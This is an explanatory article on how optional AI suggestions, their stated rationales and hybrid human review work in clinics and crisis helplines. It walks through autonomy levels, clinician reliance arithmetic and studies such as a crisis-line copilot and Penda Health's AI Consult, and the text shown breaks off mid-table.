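# Optional AI suggestions, explained rationales and hybrid oversight in high-stakes care

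## What the proposal is and the terms it needs

Hospitals, clinics and crisis lines use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare work that a clinician then approves, changes or rejects. The software may propose a diagnosis, check a list of medicines for dangerous combinations, or draft the next message to somebody in distress. "Clinician" here means anyone who makes care decisions as a professional or trained volunteer: doctors, nurses, clinical officers and crisis counsellors. Clinical officers diagnose and treat patients but don't have a doctor's degree, and they often work where doctors are few.

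The case for working this way starts with a shortage of staff. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a field where demand far exceeds supply and counsellors handle several text conversations at once while managing suicide risk. *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (Rose, Clemens and colleagues, 2026) describes patients with several illnesses and growing lists of medicines, which short-staffed services must review under time pressure. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid makes the argument too. It expects clinical AI to expand access to care without replacing the doctor-patient relationship, according to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026).

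Under the proposal, AI adds capacity while a person still decides. These aims conflict because AI frees staff time only to the extent that staff do less for each patient, and the time clinicians spend checking the AI's work reduces that saving.

The proposal uses three devices to keep the decision with the clinician. An optional suggestion is AI output that a clinician may accept, edit or ignore, and that has no effect by itself. A rationale accompanies a suggestion and gives its reasons, evidence or uncertainty so that the clinician can check it. Hybrid oversight divides the work of preparing, checking and approving care decisions between AI and people.

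### One patient, three devices

Ruth, an invented patient aged 61, arrives at a rural clinic breathless and with swollen ankles. One clinical officer is on duty and thirty people are waiting. He enters her symptoms and readings, and the software displays a probable diagnosis of heart failure and a proposed diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The suggestion is optional because the officer can prescribe the drug, change the dose or close the window.

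Next to the proposal he sees its rationale, which consists of the findings behind it, a link to a treatment guideline, and a warning that the last kidney test in her record is fourteen months old. The rationale lets him check the proposal rather than simply trust or distrust it. He can look up whether the guideline covers a patient like Ruth, and he can repeat the test.

Hybrid oversight concerns who does which part of the work. Suppose that in Ruth's district the software asks the opening questions and drafts a plan, the officer examines her, and a hospital physician reviews every high-risk plan before treatment starts. Other services could divide the work differently. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) proposes that AI reply alone to people under low stress, with their consent, while a moderator reviews replies at moderate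 stress and a professional steps in at high stress. One practitioner could then supervise several conversations. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act autonomously for some patients and only support clinicians with the others. Both schemes are hybrid, and in both some people would receive a response that no clinician approved, so a patient can learn very little from the word "hybrid" alone.

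Designers often combine the devices. Rose and colleagues propose a framework for reviewing medicines in which recommendations are advisory and clinicians may accept, modify or reject them. Each recommendation comes with a short rationale, linked evidence and a signal of uncertainty, and clinicians govern how the system learns from their overrides. Rose and colleagues leave the framework's implementation and evaluation to later work. In *Envisioning an AI-Enhanced Mental Health Ecosystem*, Sim and Choo (2025) propose a similar combination for peer support, partly because participants in their early study wanted suggestions that were "advisory rather than directive".

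### Authority, influence and agency

Who decided that Ruth would take the diuretic? On paper, the clinical officer did. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle what is done for a patient, together with the practical means to use it, and the practical means are easy to forget. An officer who may refuse any suggestion, but who has four minutes per patient and no way to repeat a kidney test, holds the formal part of that authority and little else. (What the law requires of him is a separate matter.)

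Influence is any effect on the decision. If no diagnosis had been displayed, the officer might have thought of Ruth's kidneys first. If the displayed diagnosis led him to think of her heart instead, it influenced her care even though the software had no power to act.

Agency is a person's capacity to form a judgement of their own and act on it. A person can lose some of it while keeping their formal authority. If the officer reads "heart failure" before he has thought about Ruth, finds it plausible and signs, he has used his authority without forming a judgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction in bioethics between technical oversight of algorithmic outputs and "meaningful human control", under which clinicians keep enough room to deliberate that they can notice and override an output that does not fit the patient.

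The loss can be invisible when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, because the clinician overrides nothing and the log shows only that they agreed. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on this problem. When AI confirms a clinician's first impression, the clinician tends to take the agreement at face value, which produces "false confirmation" errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are.

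Ruth's agency is at stake as well as the officer's. A diuretic will make her need the toilet often, and there is none near her stall. Omeljančiuk and colleagues follow the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who divided clinical judgement into what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software can help a good deal with diagnosis and with listing treatments. But what should be done depends on Ruth's life, which she has to describe to someone who listens, and an officer who signs the software's suggestion may never ask her about it.

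The clinician's agency is distinct from the patient's. A clinician who fully controls the software can still make decisions without consulting the patient. And some patients might prefer an immediate answer from a machine to an appointment in three weeks, in which case protecting the clinician's role takes that choice away from them.

### How much the AI may do on its own

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) proposes a clinical autonomy gradient with five levels. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to Ruth.

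| Level | Name | What it could look like for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the guideline on heart failure |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It proposes a diagnosis and a drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the prescription, which goes to the pharmacy once the officer confirms it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It adjusts her dose within fixed limits, and nobody approves the single change |
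| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It runs her treatment over months and revises the plan as her condition changes |

One of the two most important boundaries is the action-enablement boundary between A1 and A2, where the AI starts preparing actions that are ready to run. Liu requires an explicit, informed authorisation of the individual case before the system releases such an action. The officer keeps his formal authority, since he still has to approve it. But at A1 he must write the prescription himself if he agrees with the AI, whereas at A2 he can agree with one click and disagreeing takes more work.

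The delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, is where actions begin to run without anyone approving the individual case at the time. For example, a person may have approved a dosing rule months ago, but nobody approves each dose the system gives under it.

Liu classifies a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can be at A0 for one job and at A3 for another. Liu treats influence on decisions separately from the authority to execute them. This separation is useful because a low level does not imply a small effect. For example, a diagnostic tool at A1 whose advice clinicians nearly always follow affects care more than an A3 tool that sends out appointment reminders.

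Other work draws the line in much the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical step from advice to delegated execution at Level 3 of its own scale, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. The physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* distinguished consulting a tool from delegating work to it, although the interview briefing had not introduced that distinction. This suggests that the line is a natural one, but it is not evidence that either side is safe, and Liu does not claim to have such evidence. The worked applications only illustrate how to assign levels, and independent evaluators have yet to establish whether different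 assessors would agree on them.

An optional suggestion belongs at A1 if it is advice and at A2 if it is ready to use. The crisis line that Pham and colleagues studied shows how easily advice becomes ready-to-use output. Its counsellors call up a draft reply in a side panel, then edit it, discard it or send it unchanged. A reply that needs only a click looks like A2 on Liu's definition, whatever the software's makers call it. Above the delegation boundary, suggestions are no longer optional because there is no chance to decline them.

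Providing a rationale does not determine a system's level. At A2 or below, the clinician can see the rationale before deciding. At A3 or above, it comes after the action and serves as a record for audit. Hybrid oversight can be used at almost any level. The review of Ruth's plan before treatment keeps the system at A2 or below, while the automatic replies to people under low stress and the delegated cases in Jia and colleagues are at A3.

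A system's level of autonomy can also change over time. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that the association released a non-binding framework in October 2026 on the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Liu regards greater autonomy as optional and thinks A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* objects that merely requiring a "human in the loop" leaves open how much review is still meaningful as the AI does more. This objection applies at every level of autonomy.

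### When it is right to follow the advice

An override is a decision that departs from the AI's suggestion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, Ruth's urine test might show heavy protein, which points to her kidneys, but the officer signs for heart failure because the AI suggested it.

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A clinician's job may force her to rely on a system she distrusts, so questionnaires about trust cannot show whether people follow the right advice. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies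 with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Novices took part in 20 of them and people with experience of the domain or of AI in only two, so the studies provide limited evidence about clinicians.

The definition is awkward because the officer does not know, when he signs, whether the software is right about Ruth. Two patients may look identical to him, yet the definition would have him accept the advice for one because it is correct and reject the advice for the other because it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers an alternative, strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the clinician follows AI that he could expect to do better than himself. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the usual definition mixes up the skill of estimating how likely the AI is to be right with the skill of choosing well given that estimate.

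The objection holds for judging the officer, because he can rely on the AI sensibly and still be unlucky. But the outcome is what matters for Ruth, so the outcome-based definition remains better for assessing how a design affects patients.

### What the clinician and the AI score together

Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its suggestion is right. The accuracy of the pair, clinician and AI together, is then

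p × (chance the final answer is right when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (chance it is right when the AI is wrong).

Suppose a clinician alone is right in 80% of cases and the AI alone in 90%. Suppose also that the clinician's final answer is right 95% of the time when the AI is right, and 30% of the time when the AI is wrong. Together they are right in 88.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885), which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the AI alone.

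The AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but the clinician wrongly rejects 45 of those answers. It is wrong in the other 100, and she corrects 30. Because she introduces more errors than she corrects, the pair gets 15 fewer cases right than the AI would alone.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorts such results into four categories. If each case is a yes-or-no question, the pair shows 855 cases of correct adherence, 70 of detrimental adherence, 30 of corrective overriding and 45 of detrimental overriding. The pair's total score of 88.5% does not show whether the clinician should defer more or less, because opposite faults can produce the same total. She did worse than the AI alone because she rejected 45 good suggestions, but most of her errors came from accepting 70 bad ones.

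Automation bias may account for some of those 70, but these figures aren't enough to tell how many. If her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, she would have been right unaided in about 80 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong, and the advice would have caused 50 errors. But cases that are hard for software may also be hard for people, in which case the advice caused fewer. To measure the effect, a researcher needs either the answer she gave before seeing the AI's advice or a comparison group without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods and computes acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice.

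The clinician and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces by overriding its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, she has to correct more than 45% of its errors. That threshold rises as the AI becomes more accurate. At 98% accuracy, the same 5% rate would introduce 49 errors in 1,000 cases, while the AI would make only 20, so the pair would do worse than the AI alone even if she corrected all 20.

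A right to override therefore does not by itself improve decisions. This clinician overrides 75 suggestions in 1,000. If all 75 had been AI errors, the pair would have reached 97.5% accuracy; if all had been correct advice, accuracy would have fallen to 82.5%. Her right to override and the number of overrides are the same in both cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same point with a weaker AI, where accuracy ranges from 33.3% to 100% depending on which recommendations people override. The right helps only to the extent that the clinician can tell good advice from bad, and making suggestions optional does not alone improve that ability.

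Whether 88.5% is good enough depends on the comparison. This pair would meet the American roadmap's "better than today" standard for clinical AI when compared with a clinician working alone at 80%. A hospital that could run the software unaided might ask what the clinician adds. Accuracy can't be used to settle that, because it counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as one error each and doesn't measure whether anybody asked Ruth about her stall. The formula also requires cases with a right answer, whereas a message to a person in crisis may have several good replies and no agreed way to mark them.

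## Suggestions the clinician asks for

The simplest way to make a suggestion optional is to show it only when the clinician asks. Pham and colleagues studied a crisis line in India where counsellors chat with clients on WhatsApp. Its AI "copilot" drafts nothing until a counsellor calls it. The drafts follow the organisation's training guidelines and stay in a side panel, and the client receives nothing until the counsellor presses send.

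A counsellor who chooses when to ask for a suggestion can read the client's message and work out her own answer first. If she doesn't want help, she never sees a draft, whereas other systems display suggestions unasked. But she has to notice that she could use help, call the copilot, wait for the draft and read it, all while the client waits.

The size of the suggestion also matters, because a smaller one leaves the counsellor more of the judgement and more of the typing. Suppose a client writes that he hasn't slept since his father died and that he has been saving up his tablets. A whole draft might offer condolences, mention the lost sleep and then ask about the tablets. The AI has then chosen what to acknowledge, what to ask and in which order. If it offers only a phrase about his loss, the counsellor still makes those choices. A safety flag would point to the tablets and leave all the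 wording to her, and a nudge might remind her not to rush into advice.

Safety flags are poorly suited to an on-request design, though, because a counsellor who has overlooked a mention of tablets has no reason to ask whether she missed anything.

### The copilot on the Indian crisis line

The helpline introduced its copilot to more than 200 counsellors, both volunteers and full-time staff, on 8 March 2025. Pham and colleagues followed its use until October. They interviewed 20 counsellors, watched 8 at work for about half an hour each, collected 56 survey responses and analysed 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors.

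Of the 56 survey respondents, 55 (98.2%) rated the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, and 89.3% expected to keep using it. Most said it made them more efficient (80.4%), lowered their stress (78.6%) and helped them frame their sentences (83.9%). Fewer (53.6%) agreed that moving to the copilot fitted their approach to counselling.

These figures come from a survey sent to 69 counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, so they leave out anyone who gave up sooner or never started. The helpline's leadership also helped recruit respondents, which may have discouraged complaints. For the interviews, Pham and colleagues deliberately included non-users. Coders labelled a quarter of the interviewees as never having used the copilot, so counsellors evidently could choose not to ask for suggestions. Use varied widely among the 28 counsellors whom the researchers interviewed or watched.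 By March 2026, seven had called the copilot fewer than 100 times and two had called it more than 10,000 times.

#### What counsellors changed

Pham and colleagues compared each draft with the message the counsellor sent, using BLEU, a measure of overlap in words and word sequences on which identical texts score 1. They excluded drafts that counsellors rejected and pairs that scored above 0.9, which usually differed only in punctuation or a word or two. That left 27,778 messages with substantial edits. A language model labelled the edits, and the researchers checked a random subset of the labels.

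| Edit | Share of substantially edited messages |
|---|---|
| Removed a question | 55.0% |
| Removed a statement of empathy | 33.5% |
| Changed a question | 25.7% |
| Made the message more specific | 16.5% |
| Added a statement of empathy | 7.5% |

One message can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. (They also imply a total of about 27,020 messages rather than 27,778, but the gap is too small to change the order.)

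In one case, the copilot drafted a reply telling a client who felt constantly blamed that the counsellor was there to listen, and asking what the client would like to talk about next. The counsellor sent the first part and cut the question. During the shadowing sessions, some counsellors removed or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. Others complained that the copilot moved on to coping techniques too soon. These edits seem to show real judgement, because the counsellor has a view of how fast the conversation should go and corrects the draft to match it.

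But cutting is also the easiest way to edit. When a counsellor trims the end of a draft, the AI's draft still determines what the message is about. The much smaller shares for added empathy and detail suggest that counsellors more often cut the AI's message than built on it.

The remaining 66,431 messages, 70.5% of the total, are harder to interpret because they appear to mix rejected drafts with drafts that counsellors sent nearly unchanged. If almost all of them were sent, counsellors used about 70% of all drafts nearly unchanged, but the figure falls to about 35% if half were rejected. Pham and colleagues write that counsellors "frequently accepted" suggestions, but they don't give the split. A few very heavy users could also account for much of the total. Even an exact acceptance rate would not show whether counsellors sent drafts unchanged because they had considered them and agreed,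 or because they were busy with other chats.

#### Whose words they are

Many counsellors worried about authenticity. "They're still not my sentences," said one. Only 10.7% of survey respondents raised the matter, but coders found it in 90% of the interviews. Part of the gap comes from the method. The survey figure counts people who mentioned authenticity unprompted in an open answer, which makes it a low estimate, while an interview counted if any one of three coders saw the theme in it. The worry did affect behaviour: 70% of interviewees described using the copilot less after a client asked whether they were an AI. (Clients of this helpline sometimes suspect that of counsellors working without AI, as Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, found.)

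Pham and colleagues conclude that asking counsellors to approve or edit whole drafts may favour efficiency over their engagement with the client. More than half of the interviewees also feared that their own skills would suffer. The researchers suggest limiting the number of drafts per conversation, allowing the copilot only in certain phases, or offering components such as a statement of empathy or a safety flag. They also propose a more radical option, in which clients who are willing would talk to an AI, with a human available if needed. Counsellors would then have fewer clients and could use tools designed for engagement rather than speed.

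The argument is plausible, but the study didn't test it, because every counsellor used the same design. There is also some evidence against it from one counsellor, who said that the copilot "gives a moment to think" and takes over part of the emotional load. Somebody exhausted by several traumatic conversations at once may be more present with a draft than without one. Pham and colleagues say it is unclear whether smaller suggestions would save as much time.

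#### Whether clients were better off

The study did not measure client outcomes such as distress, satisfaction or whether clients stayed in the conversation, and it had no comparison group of counsellors working without the copilot. Pham and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call counsellors' acceptance necessary but insufficient evidence that care improves.

They do mention earlier work at the same helpline, in which a copilot improved counselling quality on 23 metrics. That would be the most relevant evidence, but they give no reference for it and don't say what the metrics were, whether people or software did the scoring, or how large the gains were. Without those details, readers can infer very little about quality from the number of metrics that improved.

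Several researchers declare interests in health technology. Swaminathan, one of three joint first authors, works for Benchmark Health and holds equity in that company and two others. Another researcher works for Coherence Health, and the senior researcher, Nigam Shah, co-founded two healthcare data companies. Verma, who helped to conceive the study, belongs to the Vandrevala Foundation, which runs the helpline. No researcher declares a stake in the copilot itself. Still, people with a professional interest in clinical AI and in this helpline designed the study and interpreted the interviews, which is one more reason to have client outcomes measured independently.

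### Phrases and past conversations instead of drafts

HAILEY, an earlier system for volunteers on the peer-support platform TalkLife, works with single sentences. A volunteer who has started writing a reply to a post can press a button for feedback. HAILEY then proposes a sentence to insert or a more empathic replacement for one the volunteer has written. The volunteer can accept the change, ignore it or ask for another.

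Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, randomly assigned 300 TalkLife supporters to write replies with or without HAILEY. A model that scores the empathy of a text from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the unassisted ones 1.48, an increase of 19.6%. The increase was 38.9% among supporters who said they found it difficult to give support. When other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups, they judged the assisted reply more empathic 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37%, and saw no difference in the rest.

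The suggestions changed the text in the intended direction, and people noticed, though by a smaller margin than the headline percentage might suggest. Both averages are also low on a scale that runs to 6. The supporters wrote their replies outside the live platform, and the people who had posted never received them, so the trial can't show whether anyone in distress felt better understood. Keeping the replies off the platform was still a sensible precaution. Neville (2025) recalls in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, that the peer-support platform Koko caused a public outcry when it used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite messages to people who were seeking help and had not given informed consent.

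*Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* describes how a Dutch helpline, 113 Suicide Prevention, took a different approach and searched its own archive. Rising demand and the field's difficulty keeping counsellors prompted the project. The helpline handled more than 57,000 chats and 35,000 calls in 2018, a third more than in 2017.

The later version of the tool uses BERT, a language model that can turn a passage of text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If **a** stands for the current chat and **b** for a situation from an earlier one, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

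similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The tool displays the five most similar situations from earlier successful conversations. A counsellor can see how a colleague handled a similar situation, but she has to write the reply herself, whereas counsellors on the Indian line could send a suggestion with one click.

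Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2025) tested this tool in a randomised trial at the helpline, reported in *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system*. They gave it to 27 counsellors, while 21 others worked as usual. After each shift, the counsellors rated their self-efficacy, or confidence that they could do the job well. Across 188 rated shifts, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.36).

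With only 48 counsellors, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of a tool like this. If the search results show a counsellor something she would have overlooked, her replies may improve while her confidence drops. Salmi and colleagues found that counsellors used the tool often in long conversations, which suggests they wanted it for the difficult ones. But they often consulted it at the wrong moment, for example after replying. When they used it in time, it gave them something usable in 53 of 64 conversations. An on-request tool depends on counsellors consulting it at the right moment, which is hard to do in the middle of a conversation about suicide.

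These two trials can't settle whether smaller units are better than whole drafts, because neither had a group that received whole drafts. They also measured different outcomes. Sharma and colleagues measured the empathy of written replies, and Salmi and colleagues measured counsellors' confidence. *Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes AI-supported practice and feedback for peer counsellors outside live conversations. This would remove the problem of timing but leave the counsellor without help when an unfamiliar situation comes up.

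### When nobody asks

An on-request tool helps only if the clinician suspects that she needs it. Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and feels unsure in 250 cases that include 120 of her 200 errors. If she asked for advice only when she felt unsure, and always followed it, a perfect AI would raise her total to 920. No improvement in the AI could remove the other 80 errors, because she feels sure in those cases and would not ask.

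The same restriction also protects her. She feels sure and is right in 670 cases, and since she doesn't ask about those, bad advice can't lead her to change a correct answer. How well the design works therefore depends on how closely her doubts match her errors, and that depends more on the clinician than on the software.

Counsellors on the Indian line mostly asked for suggestions when they knew they were in difficulty. In the interviews, 90% described calling the copilot when they felt stuck and 85% when they felt overloaded. The peer supporters in Sim and Choo's early study also found suggestions especially useful when they were unsure how to respond.

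But 70% of the interviewees in India also said the copilot had caught something they had missed. One counsellor learned from a draft that a client's husband was absent, and said this changed her whole view of the case. She was unlikely to have asked the copilot about his absence, because she hadn't noticed it. Counsellors probably make such discoveries while asking for something else, such as help with phrasing, so those who write fluently would make fewer of them.

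Some counsellors stop asking for suggestions when the risk is highest. One with less than six months' experience said that in high-risk cases she could write a better response than the copilot's in the time she would spend waiting for it. In the survey, 19.6% of respondents said the copilot helped most with suicidal or self-injuring clients, and 14.3% said it helped least with them. Only 45% of the newest counsellors agreed that it helped them keep clients safe, compared with 75% to 86% of the more experienced groups. The groups were small (the most experienced had seven members), but the pattern counts against the hope that optional help will reach beginners first.

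#### Emergency doctors and the length of the shift

A trial in emergency medicine measured how often doctors ask for AI suggestions. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on the trial, which was published in Nature Medicine. It tested SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several large language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department, with 1,138 patients in two parallel units. Doctors in one unit could open SHAKED, and doctors in the other worked as usual.

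Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled suggestions clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Yet patients stayed for 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultation cycles were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.077). Because the study compared only one unit with SHAKED and one without, other differences between the units could also have hidden or produced an effect.

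Meanwhile, according to Yesil, doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study period, and each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). For example, a doctor who opens SHAKED for 60% of patients at the start of a shift has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the odds ratio stays the same throughout the shift, her odds after four hours are 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, so she opens it for about 29% of patients. After eight hours she opens it for about 10%.

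Yesil attributes the whole decline to fatigue, but the figures don't establish that. The fall from 68% to 30% happened over four weeks, so the novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned for which patients the system was useful. Fatigue fits the hourly decline better, but there could be other causes. The department may get busier during the shift, or doctors may need less advice after seeing several similar patients. Researchers would have to measure crowding and tiredness directly to separate these explanations.

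The doctors were far more likely to open SHAKED for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98), which Yesil interprets as selective use for complex decisions. If that is right, some of the decline may be sensible, because the doctors stopped using the tool where it added little. The worry is that they may also have stopped using it late at night for patients whose complexity they failed to notice.

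Low use changes what a trial can find. If the software has no effect when it stays closed, then

average effect of offering the tool = share of cases in which clinicians open it × average effect when they do.

If opening a tool saved 15 minutes, the average saving per patient would be 10.2 minutes if doctors opened it for 68% of patients, but only 4.5 minutes if they opened it for 30%. The identical lengths of stay in the two units therefore don't show that SHAKED is useless to a doctor who opens it. However, a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know the average saving across all patients. Researchers also can't find the effect of opening the tool by comparing patients for whom doctors opened it with those for whom they didn't, because doctors had reasons for choosing those patients.

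A doctor who doesn't open the software keeps her authority and forms her own judgement. She hasn't overridden anything, because she never saw a suggestion. But the hospital can't tell from its log whether she had good reason to work without help. If she does this for most of her patients, an override rate based only on the cases where she opened the software leaves most of them out.

Pressure seems to have had opposite effects in the two services. Overloaded crisis counsellors turned to the copilot, while emergency doctors opened SHAKED less as their shifts went on. This is probably because a counsellor has to type a reply anyway, so a draft saves her work, while opening SHAKED adds a step to a consultation the doctor could finish without it. If so, busy clinicians will stop asking for help that checks their work but keep asking for help that does part of it.

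## Suggestions that appear unasked and can be declined

When an AI tool acts as a safety net, clinicians don't have to ask for its suggestions. Penda Health, a company that runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians an on-request tool called AI Consult in February 2024. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians were using it in 47% of visits eight months later. Some clinicians didn't press the button because they felt confident they could manage the case. Obong'o and colleagues recommended exploring designs that don't depend on a request, and Penda has since rebuilt AI Consult to check visits automatically.

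### Green, yellow and red

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the rebuilt version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When a clinician fills in an important field of the patient's record and moves on, the system sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The important fields are the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider, in under three seconds on average.

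| Signal | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell she can open or leave | Nothing |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

Suppose Ruth's clinical officer had this system. He enters heart failure and a diuretic, and a red pop-up warns him about her old kidney test. He has to close a red warning before he can go on, but he doesn't have to follow the advice. He can order the test, lower the dose or prescribe exactly what he had planned. The software can record that he closed the warning, but not whether he read it. If he changes the prescription, the model checks it again.

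Small design choices affect how free the clinician is in practice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Penda also had to decide how serious a problem must be to turn the signal red. Missing vital signs turn it red, but early versions also raised red alerts over gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda added the green tick later, after testing showed that clinicians without it waited in case an alert was coming.

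### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched AI Consult on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the visits of 57 clinicians who saw its signals with those of 49 who didn't. The software ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. They report 39,849 visits in total, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

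A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The table gives the results for the main period, which began on 1 March.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
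| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that, by the panel's standard, more than half of the visits without AI included a treatment error. Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a fall of 7.2 percentage points, which is a 12.7% reduction from a baseline of about 57%. The same calculation gives a baseline of about 35% for diagnostic errors. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high baseline and a non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated the reductions.

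The physicians also disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rated records rather than consultations, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. Part of the improvement may therefore be in what clinicians wrote down rather than what they did. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others weren't feeling better. Chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.234), and only about 39% of patients answered.

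#### Alerts that stayed red

Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on the advice was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last signal in at least one category was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts addressed the flagged problems hardly more often than clinicians who couldn't.

Penda responded with what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues coached the clinicians each week, and Penda told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how it ranked against her peers'. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The effect on errors also grew from the first month, when treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI and the confidence interval included no effect (−3.0% to 11.1%).

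Korom and colleagues credit the active deployment for much of this. They may be right, but Penda also spent the first month fixing slow responses and adjusting the alerts, so the study can't separate the effects of persuasion and better software. A clinician could still decline the advice in any alert, but her manager would now know, and she would drop in a ranking.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the records. Seven of its employees are among the authors, and the tool runs on its model. Hiding the groups from the raters protects the individual ratings, but not the choice of what to measure and which results to put first, so an evaluation with other funders was useful.

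### The randomised trial

Such a trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

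The trial was cluster-randomised by clinical officer, so all of an officer's patients were in the same group. Of 103 officers in 16 clinics, 52 worked with AI Consult and 51 without. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The tool again used GPT-4o. Officers could accept, modify or disregard its advice, and the researchers added no incentives to follow it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who didn't know which group each patient was in classified the events.

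After exclusions and losses to follow-up, the analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 nevertheless favoured AI, though not significantly (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, p = 0.13).

#### How the two figures can disagree

From the raw counts of patients with and without a failure,

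crude odds ratio = (102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08.

That is 8% higher odds of failure with AI, but the odds are 23% lower with AI after adjusting for which officer and clinic treated each patient. An invented example with two clinics shows why this adjustment can reverse the result.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
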